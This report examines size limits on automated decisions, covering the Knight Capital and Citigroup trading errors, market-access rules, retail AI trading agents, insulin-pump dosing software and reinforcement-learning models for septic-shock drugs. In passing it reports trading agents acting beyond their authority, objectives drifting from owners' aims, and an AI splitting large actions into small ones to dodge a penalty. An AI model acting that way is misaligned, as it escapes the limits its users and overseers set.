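### Knight Capital and the missing running total

Automated trading can get size wrong without any AI. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital received 212 small customer orders and responded with over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

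Knight's order router divided each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counting to a different part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg, which no longer had a count to stop it when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling.

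Knight traded more than 397 million shares, or about 100 per trade. Each trade was ordinary, so a cap on order size would have let them all through. Together they left Knight with about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of stocks it had sold without owning them, and it lost over $460 million. The choice of action was sound, because customers had ordered trades in these stocks. Knight would have avoided the loss if the router had stopped at the quantities they ordered.

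Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but had never connected it to anything that could stop orders. Staff had to enforce the limit by watching a monitoring tool that sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent staff 97 e-mails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

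While searching for the fault, Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, so incoming orders activated Power Peg there too. The SEC criticized Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the market access rule.

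### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading business had hard limits on single orders but still had none on their total. On 2 May 2022, a trader there who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

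The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a failed data feed hid the mistake. The system couldn't find the unit price and used −1 instead, so the field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Several layers of limits then applied to the order.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
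| The trading system rejected | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped | 42 | $24.6 billion |

(Subtraction leaves $26 billion for the last row. The difference matches the $1.4 billion of shares that Citigroup actually sold, so the FCA's figure presumably leaves those out.)

The trading algorithm spread the sales over the day, so only a small part had gone through when the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after entering the order. By then a broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Splitting the order into pieces gave the Citigroup trader time to find the error, though at Knight it had kept the error below anyone's size limit.

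The soft limits had no effect. The system listed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 visible. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, 65 of them were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader overrode all the soft ones without having to scroll down. The whole basket had a soft limit of $100 million, but because of the failed data feed, its warning showed only that the value was unavailable. A final confirmation box did show the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

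The hard blocks worked, but they applied to each stock separately. One stopped any order above $2 billion, and another stopped any order above 200 million shares. With 349 stocks, a basket could approach $700 billion without breaking the $2 billion limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, and the FCA found that a similar limit in London would have stopped every order.

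Citigroup had loosened another control, which suspended trading in a stock when the price moved too far after an order arrived. It raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and didn't review it again until after the incident. A temporary increase in a limit is easy to forget because it causes no failures until the old limit would have been needed.

Afterwards, Citigroup added a hard limit of $4 billion per basket in London and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. The basket limit is still 69 times what the trader had meant to sell. A mistaken order of $3.9 billion would get through, though other controls might catch parts of it. A desk that sometimes needs to make very large trades can't set its limit close to the size of an ordinary trade, so such a limit can prevent the worst errors but not all expensive ones. The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6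 million in total.

### Limits that the law requires

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires both kinds of limit that these cases lacked. A broker's controls must be designed to stop duplicate orders, as well as erroneous orders that exceed set limits on price or size, individually or over a short period. They must also stop orders that would take a customer or the broker past a set total of credit or capital. The controls must act before an order reaches the market, so Knight's monitoring tool, which showed positions only after the trades, didn't qualify. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

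The EU's requirements are more detailed. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), firms that trade by algorithm must have:

- Maximum values and volumes for each order, limits on its price, and a maximum number of messages to the exchange.
- Limits on market and credit risk, with automatic blocking of orders that would break the firm's own risk thresholds.
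- A count of how many times a strategy has repeated itself, which shuts the system down at a set number until a designated person restarts it.
- A kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders.

The count of repetitions is the control most like the safeguard that Knight's old function had lost. A kill function would have helped Knight stop, but it can't reverse completed trades, so every minute of delay would still have cost money. As the SEC describes it, the American rule doesn't separately require a kill function, although the SEC did fault Knight for having no procedure to halt its router.

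Some of the EU's limits restrict the choice of action. Before a firm starts using an algorithm, it must limit how many instruments the algorithm can trade and on how many exchanges, as well as the value of its orders and the size of its positions. The firm must also block a trader's orders for any instrument the trader is not permitted to trade.

The European Commission also distinguishes algorithms that decide what to buy from algorithms that carry out the orders. An algorithm of the first kind is exempt from the testing requirements if people place all of its orders by hand. The stated reason is that it has a smaller potential effect on the market. This distinction resembles the one between choice and size but differs from it, because an algorithm that decides what to buy may also recommend an amount and still be exempt if people place the orders.

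The European Securities and Markets Authority's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains that trading is algorithmic whenever a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader has to authorize the order before it goes out. A firm that chooses its own stocks and lets software pick only the quantity therefore has to follow the same rules as a firm that automates everything. The rules don't cover software that only points out an opportunity to a trader, provided that no algorithm executes the trade.

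ESMA also says that hard blocks are mandatory but only strongly recommends soft ones, which settles a question the Citigroup case raised about the two kinds of limit. Traders may not get a blocked order through by splitting it into smaller ones, the same method an AI can use to reduce a penalty on large actions. ESMA suggests that overriding a soft limit should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. Retyping would probably have caught the Citigroup error, because the trader would have had a second chance to put the amount in the right field.

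None of these rules sets numerical limits. Each firm chooses its own to suit its business and the risk it is willing to take, and Citigroup's $2 billion limit shows how high they can be.

### AI agents with trading accounts

Until recently, most of these rules concerned professional firms. That is changing because ordinary investors, who used to ask an AI for ideas and then place the orders themselves, can now connect an AI agent to their accounts. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began allowing this in June 2026. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can trade and pay from a customer's account within limits the customer sets. Damian Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, notes that several retail brokers have launched similar tools.

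The American rule's limit on each customer's total would still apply when an agent sends orders through a stockbroker. But the rule's thresholds concern credit and capital, and its stated aim is to protect brokers, other market participants and the financial system. An agent could lose a customer's entire $10,000 in a series of ordinary trades and might never approach those thresholds. The customer's own settings then matter most, and the record from Barton and colleagues gives little reason to expect users to adjust them when markets become more volatile.

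So far, regulators have mostly issued warnings and applied existing rules. In January 2026 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, discussed its member firms' early experiments with AI agents. It observed that agents, unlike older automation, may work across many systems and data sources, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's summary, *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI*. The News International reports that FINRA has also warned that trading agents can act beyond their authority. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that by July, after the broker Robinhood had introduced AI trading tools, American lawmakers were asking the SEC whether such trading is safe.

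In Britain, the FCA speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* predicts that systems will carry out financial decisions as well as support them, and says that accountability must remain clear. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has suggested that its rules may have to adapt, according to Carolan.

ESMA points out that the EU's main trading rules don't mention AI and that the AI Act doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk. Firms that use AI must still test it, limit its orders and be able to explain how it affects their decisions. ESMA also warns about algorithms that firms adjust repeatedly. Each adjustment may be too small to require a new test, but together they can change how the algorithm trades, just as small orders can add up to a large position.

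In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) observed that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said that if agents at many firms react to the same event in the same way, they could make a market panic worse, especially if their objectives have drifted from what their owners or the public want.

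Trading agents have already moved together on a small scale. On the first of the two platforms that Barton and colleagues studied, every account used the same model, and on 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. The record also includes 3,878 episodes in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. A cap on each account can't prevent this, because the large purchase consists of many small ones by separate owners. The danger comes from agents making similar choices, which add up to a large position only across the market as a whole.

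Breeden suggests that markets may need guardrails that slow or stop all trading if faulty AI models cause a crash. These guardrails would have to work without waiting for someone to respond to a warning, because Breeden doesn't expect people to be able to approve everything that agents do. The Bank of England and other central banks are running simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, and whether developers could build public aims into its objective.

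## Insulin pumps that set the dose

The software in automated insulin pumps adjusts the dose about every five minutes, or 288 times a day, including while the user sleeps. That is too often for anyone to approve each change. Most users have type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose (sugar) out of the blood. A doctor has already decided who gets insulin and why, so the software controls almost nothing except the size of the dose, which it can set to zero to stop the insulin.

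### From a glucose reading to a dose

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, the software forecasts where it is heading and calculates a dose, and the pump delivers the insulin. Then a new reading arrives and the cycle starts again. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ+ Technology* (2026) describes software that looks 30 minutes ahead. For the original version, Control-IQ, a quick reference guide from Tandem Diabetes Care gives these responses, with glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL):

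| Forecast glucose | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops the background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the programmed rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Can also give a separate correction dose |

Too much insulin lowers blood glucose, and a severe low can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness and kill within hours. Too little leaves glucose high, which usually damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. The pump can stop giving insulin but can't take any back, so the user has to eat sugar to counter an overdose.

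The economists' delegation model counted an overshoot and an equal undershoot as equally bad, which would be a poor rule for insulin. Suppose the right dose is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 4 units, and each unit too many does nine times as much harm as each unit too few. The dose with the lowest expected harm is then 2.2 units, which has only a 10% chance of being too large. If both errors were equally harmful, it would be 3 units. It can therefore be correct for software to deliberately give less than its best estimate of the right dose.

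### Control-IQ and the iLet

Control-IQ uses settings that a person enters, usually with a clinician. They include a background rate for each part of the day and a correction factor, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers the user's glucose. When forecast glucose is above 180, the software calculates the dose that would bring it down to 110 and delivers 60% of that dose. It gives no automatic correction within an hour of another dose. According to patient advice from Cambridge University Hospitals, the calculation also accounts for insulin on board, which is insulin from earlier doses that is still working.

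If the forecast is 230, one unit lowers glucose by 40, and one unit is still working, the full correction is

(230 − 110)/40 − 1 = 2 units,

and the pump gives 1.2. If somebody had entered a correction factor of 20 by mistake, the same formula would give 3 units. The 60% rule shrinks such an error but doesn't bound it, because the dose grows with the setting, just as Google's spending limits grow with the advertiser's budget. The difference is that Control-IQ can't change the setting itself.

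*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck, Damiano et al., 2022) tested the iLet bionic pancreas, which takes over far more. It needs only the user's body weight to start, then adapts to the user's insulin needs. Nobody can enter or change a dose, so nobody can mistype one. Before eating, the user picks "usual for me", "more" or "less" for that meal, and the pump sets the dose, immediately giving about 75% of the insulin it estimates the meal will need.

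| | Control-IQ | iLet |
|---|---|---|
| Information at the start | Insulin settings, weight and total daily insulin | Weight |
| Glucose target | Fixed ranges, with separate ones for sleep and exercise | 120 mg/dL, or 110 or 130 if the user prefers |
| Meals | User counts carbohydrates and orders a dose | User picks one of three meal sizes |
| High glucose | Automatic corrections, and the user can add more | Automatic corrections only |
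| No sensor data | Programmed rate, up to 3 units an hour | The background rate it has learned |

Control-IQ can set the wrong dose if a person has entered a wrong number, and the iLet can do so if it estimates the user's needs incorrectly. The iLet also gives the user less opportunity to correct its mistakes.

### What the trials found

The main trial of Control-IQ followed 168 people aged 14 and over for six months. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180, rose from 61% to 71% for people using Control-IQ and stayed at 59% for people using an ordinary pump and a sensor. Russell and colleagues report that HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, ended up 0.3 percentage points lower with Control-IQ.

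*Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* gives the results of a later 13-week trial in 102 children aged 2 to 6. Time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with Control-IQ and from 54.9% to 55.9% with standard care. There were two severe lows among the 68 children using Control-IQ and one among the other 34. The rates are the same, but three events are too few to show much.

In the iLet trial, Russell and colleagues assigned 219 people aged 6 and over to the iLet and 107 to their usual care for 13 weeks. Time in range rose from 51% to 65% with the iLet and from 51% to 54% with usual care. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care.

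The iLet group had ten episodes of severe low blood sugar and the usual-care group had three, or 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 person-years. These are too few to show whether the iLet raises the risk, lowers it or has no effect. Sensor readings are somewhat reassuring, because the median time below 54 mg/dL was about the same in both groups (0.3% and 0.2%).

Control-IQ and the iLet increased time in range by about the same amount relative to their comparison groups. The iLet lowered HbA1c more, but its users started with poorer glucose control, and Russell and colleagues found that such people benefited more. But 30% of the iLet's comparison group already used a partly automated pump, which would make the iLet look less effective. The trials suggest that users can give up most of the arithmetic without worse glucose control, but because of these differences, they don't show that handing over more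 of the dosing improves it.

Results outside trials look similar. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* covers more than 9,000 users, whose time in range rose by over 10 percentage points and stayed higher all year. Readings below 70 mg/dL stayed at about 1%. The analysis included only people with enough sensor data, so it leaves out many who gave up or used the system irregularly.

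### New users and new approvals

Manufacturers have since extended automated dosing to more people. The original Control-IQ was for people who needed 10 to 100 units of insulin a day. Control-IQ+, which reached the US market in 2025, is for people who need 5 to 200 units, according to Close Concerns' *Tandem announces US launch of Control-IQ+*. Its approval covers type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomized trials with 786 participants and found that automation added about 22 percentage points to time in the normal glucose range, or over five hours a day.

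In October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared another system, twiist, for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that in a 13-week trial of twiist in 307 adults, time in range rose from 57% to 73%, HbA1c fell by 0.7 points and nobody had a severe low. Clinicians who know the system say that raising its maximum background rate lets it correct high glucose quickly, even for people who rarely take mealtime doses. Raising that cap gives the software more authority over the dose without changing the algorithm.

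In November, MiniMed (2026) announced FDA clearance of its first tubeless pump, which users can wear for up to seven days.

### Dosing without meal announcements

Most automated pumps still depend on users to announce their meals. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a consensus published in October 2026 that sets requirements for a "fully closed loop". The system must work without mandatory announcements of meals or exercise, and glucose must be below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time. The three main grades require glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL for more than 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. All have the same limit on low glucose, so a manufacturer can't earn a better grade by allowing more of it.

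Meals are difficult because food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms for unannounced meals. Detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes. The algorithms caught a median of 88% of meals, and a median of 93% of their alarms were correct. A system that matched both medians would give a person eating three meals a day a false alarm about every five days, and perhaps a dose of insulin for food they hadn't eaten. Many of these results come from simulated patients, though.

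The software can respond more cautiously, but this allows some high glucose after meals. In a trial that Bellini describes, 24 adults used a new algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, for three weeks with full meal announcements and three weeks with none. Time in range was 82.3% with announcements and 73.8% without, or about two hours less a day. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2% and 0.3%, so omitting announcements didn't increase dangerous lows. But these adults already managed their diabetes well, and 24 people are too few to show how often severe lows occur.

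Small studies of other systems support this. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes one in which 16 teenagers at a camp used an open-source system for three days in each of three modes. Their average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3%, whether they counted carbohydrates, gave a rough meal size or announced nothing. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* reports an earlier trial of a closed loop in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who were on dialysis. They spent 52.8% of the time in a narrower target range with the loop and 37.7% with standard treatment. The only severe low happened during the closed-loop period, but when the loop wasn't running.

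Isaacs reports that systems based on neural networks are now in phase 3 trials, the large studies that usually come before approval. It isn't yet clear how quickly these systems adapt when a user's activity changes from day to day.

### How the pumps limit insulin

A cap on single doses gives limited protection because people's needs differ so much. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's user guide, the maximum dose is 25 units, but people who need only 10 units a day can use the pump. The limit of one automatic correction an hour restricts how fast these corrections can add up.

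Insulin on board is the kind of running total that Knight Capital's order router had lost. Suppose glucose stays at 230 for an hour because the first dose has barely started to work. Software that ignored earlier doses and had no hourly rule would order the full 3-unit correction every five minutes, or 36 units in the hour. If it subtracted insulin on board, it would order 3 units once and then nothing until some had worn off. Unlike a monthly spending total, insulin on board falls as the insulin wears off, so subtracting it limits how much is acting at one time, not how much the user gets in a day.

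The total includes only insulin the software has a record of. Tandem Diabetes Care warns users not to inject or inhale extra insulin while Control-IQ is running, because the pump may then give too much. But a tight cap can lead people to take extra insulin. In the iLet trial, two children's glucose stayed high for long periods even though the pump was giving the most insulin its algorithms allowed, and doctors prescribed them a separate long-acting insulin.

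The simplest automatic protection pauses insulin when glucose is falling. The FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate category for software that can only pause and resume an infusion. This software can still cause harm by pausing too long, but it can't raise the dose above what a person has programmed.

Pumps also need a fallback for when the sensor stops sending data. After 20 minutes without data, Control-IQ returns to the programmed background rate, with a cap of 3 units an hour. A user who needs more has to turn the automation off. The Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump from Insulet, likewise gives no more than the programmed background rate after 20 minutes, according to a copy of an FDA summary that Innolitics hosts. The iLet has no programmed rate, so it continues with the background rate it has learned, still gives meal doses, and makes corrections if the user enters a reading from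 a blood test. In the iLet's trial, sensor data were missing for about a tenth of the time the pump was in use, so fallback is a normal part of its operation.

A fallback for missing data doesn't help when the data are wrong. Hydroxyurea, a drug for some cancers and sickle cell anaemia, makes some glucose sensors read too high. Tandem Diabetes Care tells people who take it not to use Control-IQ with those sensors. The false reading would raise the dose and delay the suspension of insulin that is meant to protect the user from an overdose. Insulin on board and the hourly rule would still limit the correction doses, because neither depends on the sensor alone.

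### What the FDA requires

American regulation sets no maximum dose. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) contains the rules for this kind of software, which the agency calls special controls. It drew them up after Tandem applied for approval of Control-IQ in 2019. They require, among other things:

- Clinical data that represent the people who will use the device, with further data collection after launch if the FDA considers it necessary.
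- Proof that treatment stays safe when devices lose contact with each other, and when incoming data fall outside the specified bounds.
- A stored record of every command, as well as malfunctions, alarms and lost connections.
- A test showing that the intended users can operate the device safely.

The rules restrict the choice of equipment and drug more directly. Unless the FDA accepts an alternative, the software may take readings only from a cleared type of sensor and send commands only to a cleared type of pump. The label must name the compatible drugs and, where appropriate, their concentration. Concentration also affects the size of the dose, because a pump measures out a volume of liquid. If someone filled it with insulin five times the usual strength, every dose would be five times too large even though the screen showed the right number.

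The FDA relies mainly on evidence to control the dose itself. Its list of risks includes harm from inappropriate drug delivery, which it addresses through clinical data, software testing, user training and labelling. European trading rules also leave the numerical limits to each firm, but they require the firm to set some. The FDA's approach lets one set of rules cover both a toddler and an adult who needs 200 units a day, but a trial with a few hundred participants may miss a rare overdose. This is presumably why the agency can ask for more data after launch. It has kept using these rules for newer versions, including Control-IQ+, which it cleared in May (FDA, 2025).

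### A missing decimal point

The clearest recent failures of dose size came from numbers that users typed. The Omnipod 5's phone app lets users enter a mealtime dose by hand. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* explains that the app ignored a decimal point if it was the first character. Someone who typed ".2" for 0.2 units would see 2 units on the screen, and ".20" could become 20. The recall began in November 2023 and covered 28,919 devices in the United States, with two reported injuries and no reported deaths. Insulet released a corrected app that December.

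The app displayed the wrong dose twice, in the calculator and on a confirmation screen. Those displays were a soft limit at best, like the warnings the Citigroup trader clicked through.

A hard cap of, say, 5 units per dose would have stopped the 20-unit error. But it would have allowed 2 units in place of 0.2, and a cap low enough to stop that would also block ordinary mealtime doses for most people. A relative limit would work better for small doses. The app already calculates a recommended dose, so it could require the user to retype any entry several times larger, much as ESMA suggests for unusual trades.

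The automatic part of the pump could not have corrected the mistake. Suppose a small child receives 2 units instead of 0.2 and normally gets 0.2 units of background insulin an hour. Stopping the background insulin for five hours would offset only 1 of the 1.8 excess units.

Similar faults appeared later in the iPhone version. According to the FDA, Insulet warned users in May 2025 that the app might not recognize the decimal separator under some phone settings, so that 0.1 units became 1. Another FDA recall notice describes a fault in which holding down an entry field to magnify it while typing could duplicate a digit, turning 2 into 22. All these errors arose where a person entered a number, not in the software's dosing decisions. The iLet avoids this danger by not accepting typed doses.

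### Why delegating the size works here

The pump receives a new glucose reading every few minutes, and the effect of a slightly wrong dose shows up within an hour or two, in time for the next doses to compensate. The readings are much less useful after a single large overdose, because the insulin is already in the body when they start to fall. Unannounced meals and sudden exercise also cause trouble, because the user's needs change faster than insulin can act.

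The software also has a single measurable target, a glucose range with an upper and a lower limit. Spending more always serves the goal of the shop's click-maximizing AI, but adding insulin doesn't serve an insulin controller's goal once glucose is in range. The controller's dosing errors therefore come mostly from bad data or forecasts rather than a wrong goal, so better sensors and algorithms can reduce them. Time in range is still only a proxy for health, and it doesn't show how much work the system demands or how anxious it makes the user. For this reason, the new consensus on fully closed loops also requires trials to measure distress and quality of life, as Isaacs reports.

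Finally, the designers know that less insulin is safer, up to a point. The pump can give less when the right dose is uncertain, and Control-IQ's 60% rule builds this into every automatic correction. But a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can, within hours, develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The fallbacks therefore continue background insulin instead of stopping it. A blocked or dislodged tube is dangerous for the same reason, since the software can order more insulin without any of it reaching the body. In the iLet trial, such failures caused nearly all of the 214 reported episodes of high glucose, although none led to ketoacidosis.

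These advantages depend as much on which patients use the pump as on the software. Tandem Diabetes Care warns that nobody has evaluated Control-IQ in critically ill people, whose sensor readings may be inaccurate and whose other drugs may affect the system in unknown ways.

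## Drug decisions by AI in septic shock and prescription renewal

Patients in intensive care often need drugs whose dose changes by the hour. Many of them have sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure stays dangerously low even after intravenous fluid. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors traditionally give fluid first and then add a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Norepinephrine is the usual first choice and vasopressin the second.

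Doctors still disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give in septic shock, and when. An insulin pump's software can detect within an hour or two that a dose was slightly wrong, but in septic shock the outcome that matters is whether the patient is alive weeks later. Researchers have therefore trained AI on hospital records. The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues presented in 2018, recommends how much of each to give. OVISS, which Kalimouttou and colleagues published in JAMA in 2025, learned only when to start vasopressin.

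| | AI Clinician | OVISS |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 17,083 patients in Boston | 3,608 patients at five California hospitals |
| Decision | One of 25 dose combinations every four hours | Start vasopressin or wait, every hour |
| Reward | Survival for 90 days | Short-term recovery and survival in hospital |
| Main outside test | 79,073 admissions at 128 US hospitals | 10,217 patients at 227 US hospitals |

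### Doses from a five-by-five grid

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the AI Clinician, which divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. For each block, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states, which are groups of patients in a similar condition. It then suggests one of five dose levels for fluid and one of five for vasopressor. The lowest level of each is no dose. The AI Clinician therefore chooses from 25 actions, but they differ only in the size of the two doses.

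During training, the AI received 100 points when a patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 when a patient died. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that its doses would work better than the doctors' own. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to its recommendations.

Severe illness may explain that last result, which would make it weaker evidence in the AI's favor. Patients who are deteriorating despite treatment tend to get unusual doses, so a large gap between the doctor's dose and the AI's may be a sign of how sick they were rather than a cause of death. The researchers adjusted for what the records contained, but records leave out much of what a doctor sees at the bedside.

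### Judging a policy from past records

Both studies had to estimate how well a policy would do without using it on anyone. They used weighted importance sampling, which reuses past patients but counts some more than others. Patient i gets the weight

wᵢ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ).

μ is the probability that doctors would give treatment a in situation s, π is the probability that the AI would give it, and the product runs over all the treatment decisions for that patient. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the outcomes, Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ. A patient's weight is zero if the doctors did something the AI would never do, and large if they gave a treatment that the AI favours but doctors rarely choose.

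Suppose survival scores 100 points and death scores −100. If 100 patients each have a weight of 1 and 70 of them survive, the average is 40 points. One more patient received a dose that doctors give 1% of the time and the AI would always give, so this patient has a weight of 100. This patient's outcome alone determines whether the policy's estimated value is 70 (if the patient survived) or −30 (if the patient died).

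The problem gets worse as decisions accumulate, because the ratios multiply. If the doctors and the AI agreed half the time, independently in each four-hour block, about 267 of the 17,083 patients would have received the AI's doses for a full day, and about four for two days. Gottesman and colleagues warned in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that the number of patients who inform the estimate can be far smaller than the number in the database.

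### Rare doses look better than they are

Critics of the AI Clinician objected mainly to the large vasopressor doses it sometimes recommended, because few patients had ever received them. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* uses a similar grid of 25 dose combinations. In its records, doctors gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time, so the 20 combinations that include one accounted for the remaining 15%.

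If each of the 17,083 patients contributed 15 blocks, each of the 750 states would have roughly 340 blocks on average. About 51 of those would involve a vasopressor, or only two to three for each of the 20 combinations. States with sicker patients would have more.

An AI that looks for the best dose also tends to favor doses with little data. Suppose the usual dose gives a 70% chance of survival, and 20 rarer doses each give 60%. If the records contain ten patients for each rare dose, each has a 17% chance of showing at least eight survivors, which would make it look better than the usual dose. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 97%. The AI would then probably recommend a worse dose, even though its goal of keeping the patient alive is what doctors want. It needs more data on the rare doses or a rule that keeps it from choosing them, because a better goal wouldn't fix the problem.

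Dividing doses into a few levels also hides differences. A separate study by Brant and colleagues, in *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine 2021* (2021), used five levels, one for no drug and one for each quarter of the doses that doctors had given. The top quarter has no upper limit. If it starts at 0.45 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram of body weight per minute, a patient on 0.5 and a patient on 1.5 count as having the same treatment. The AI learns the average result for the group, and a doctor who follows its advice still has to choose the exact dose.

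Finer levels would describe the doses better but leave even fewer patients in each. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm for sepsis* instead uses an algorithm that can output any dose on a continuous scale. But hardly any two patients have had exactly the same dose, so the AI has to estimate the effect of one dose from results at nearby doses. The algorithm is from the same family as the one used by Hausknecht and Stone's soccer players, whose kicks and dashes exceeded their permitted range.

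### When to start vasopressin

OVISS avoids most of this because it chooses each hour only whether to start vasopressin, which doctors start once per patient and usually give at a fixed dose. But in the outside test, the rule it learned would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. So doctors departed from the rule in at least 56% of cases, and the estimate of what would have happened to those patients rests on other patients. Letting the AI make only this choice fixed the dose for each patient, but the rule would still nearly triple the number of patients who get the drug.

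The rule also started vasopressin earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors started it at a median of 0.37. Current guidelines suggest roughly 0.25 to 0.50, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. The estimated odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower for patients whose doctors acted as the rule would have.

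*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading such studies, calls this benefit larger than expected and advises caution. Randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a plausible range of 0.87 to 1.04. If mortality is 40%, the OVISS figure corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.88, close to the most favourable end of that range. The trials compared giving the drug with not giving it, though, and some of their secondary analyses suggest that timing matters. The reward may also have favoured vasopressin. The trials showed that such drugs reduce the need for norepinephrine, so rewarding this kind of short-term improvement could lead a policy to start vasopressin even if no extra patients survived.

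A trial can settle much of this. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes VASSPR, in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between two strategies. Doctors start a fixed dose of vasopressin when the other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute under one strategy, and 0.4 under the other. The main outcome is death within 28 days. VASSPR tests whether starting earlier is better, but it doesn't test the OVISS model, which uses more than one number. There is no comparably simple trial for the AI Clinician, whose policy chooses among 25 doses in each of 750 patient states. No randomized trial seems to have tested either system's advice on patients.

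### Ruling out dangerous doses

Researchers have tried to make dose recommendations safer without waiting for such a trial. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor and colleagues defined four hazards, each a dose clearly too large or too small for a patient in a particular condition. A simple cap couldn't identify these hazards because, as with insulin, the right dose varies too much between patients. The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors for three of the four hazards, with no clear difference for the fourth.

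Festor and colleagues then changed the reward to penalize the hazards and retrained the AI. The new version was safer, and its estimated performance was no worse. That estimate still came from past records, so it has the weaknesses described above. And unlike a hard limit, the penalty can't block a hazardous dose.

Some doses are dangerous only because they differ too much from the previous dose. Doctors raise and lower vasopressors gradually, but an AI that looks only at the patient's present state can recommend a large dose in one block and almost none in the next. Yan Jia and colleagues found such jumps in another sepsis model in 2020 and modified it to take the previous dose into account. This works like a limit on how fast the dose can change, which neither a cap nor a cumulative limit provides.

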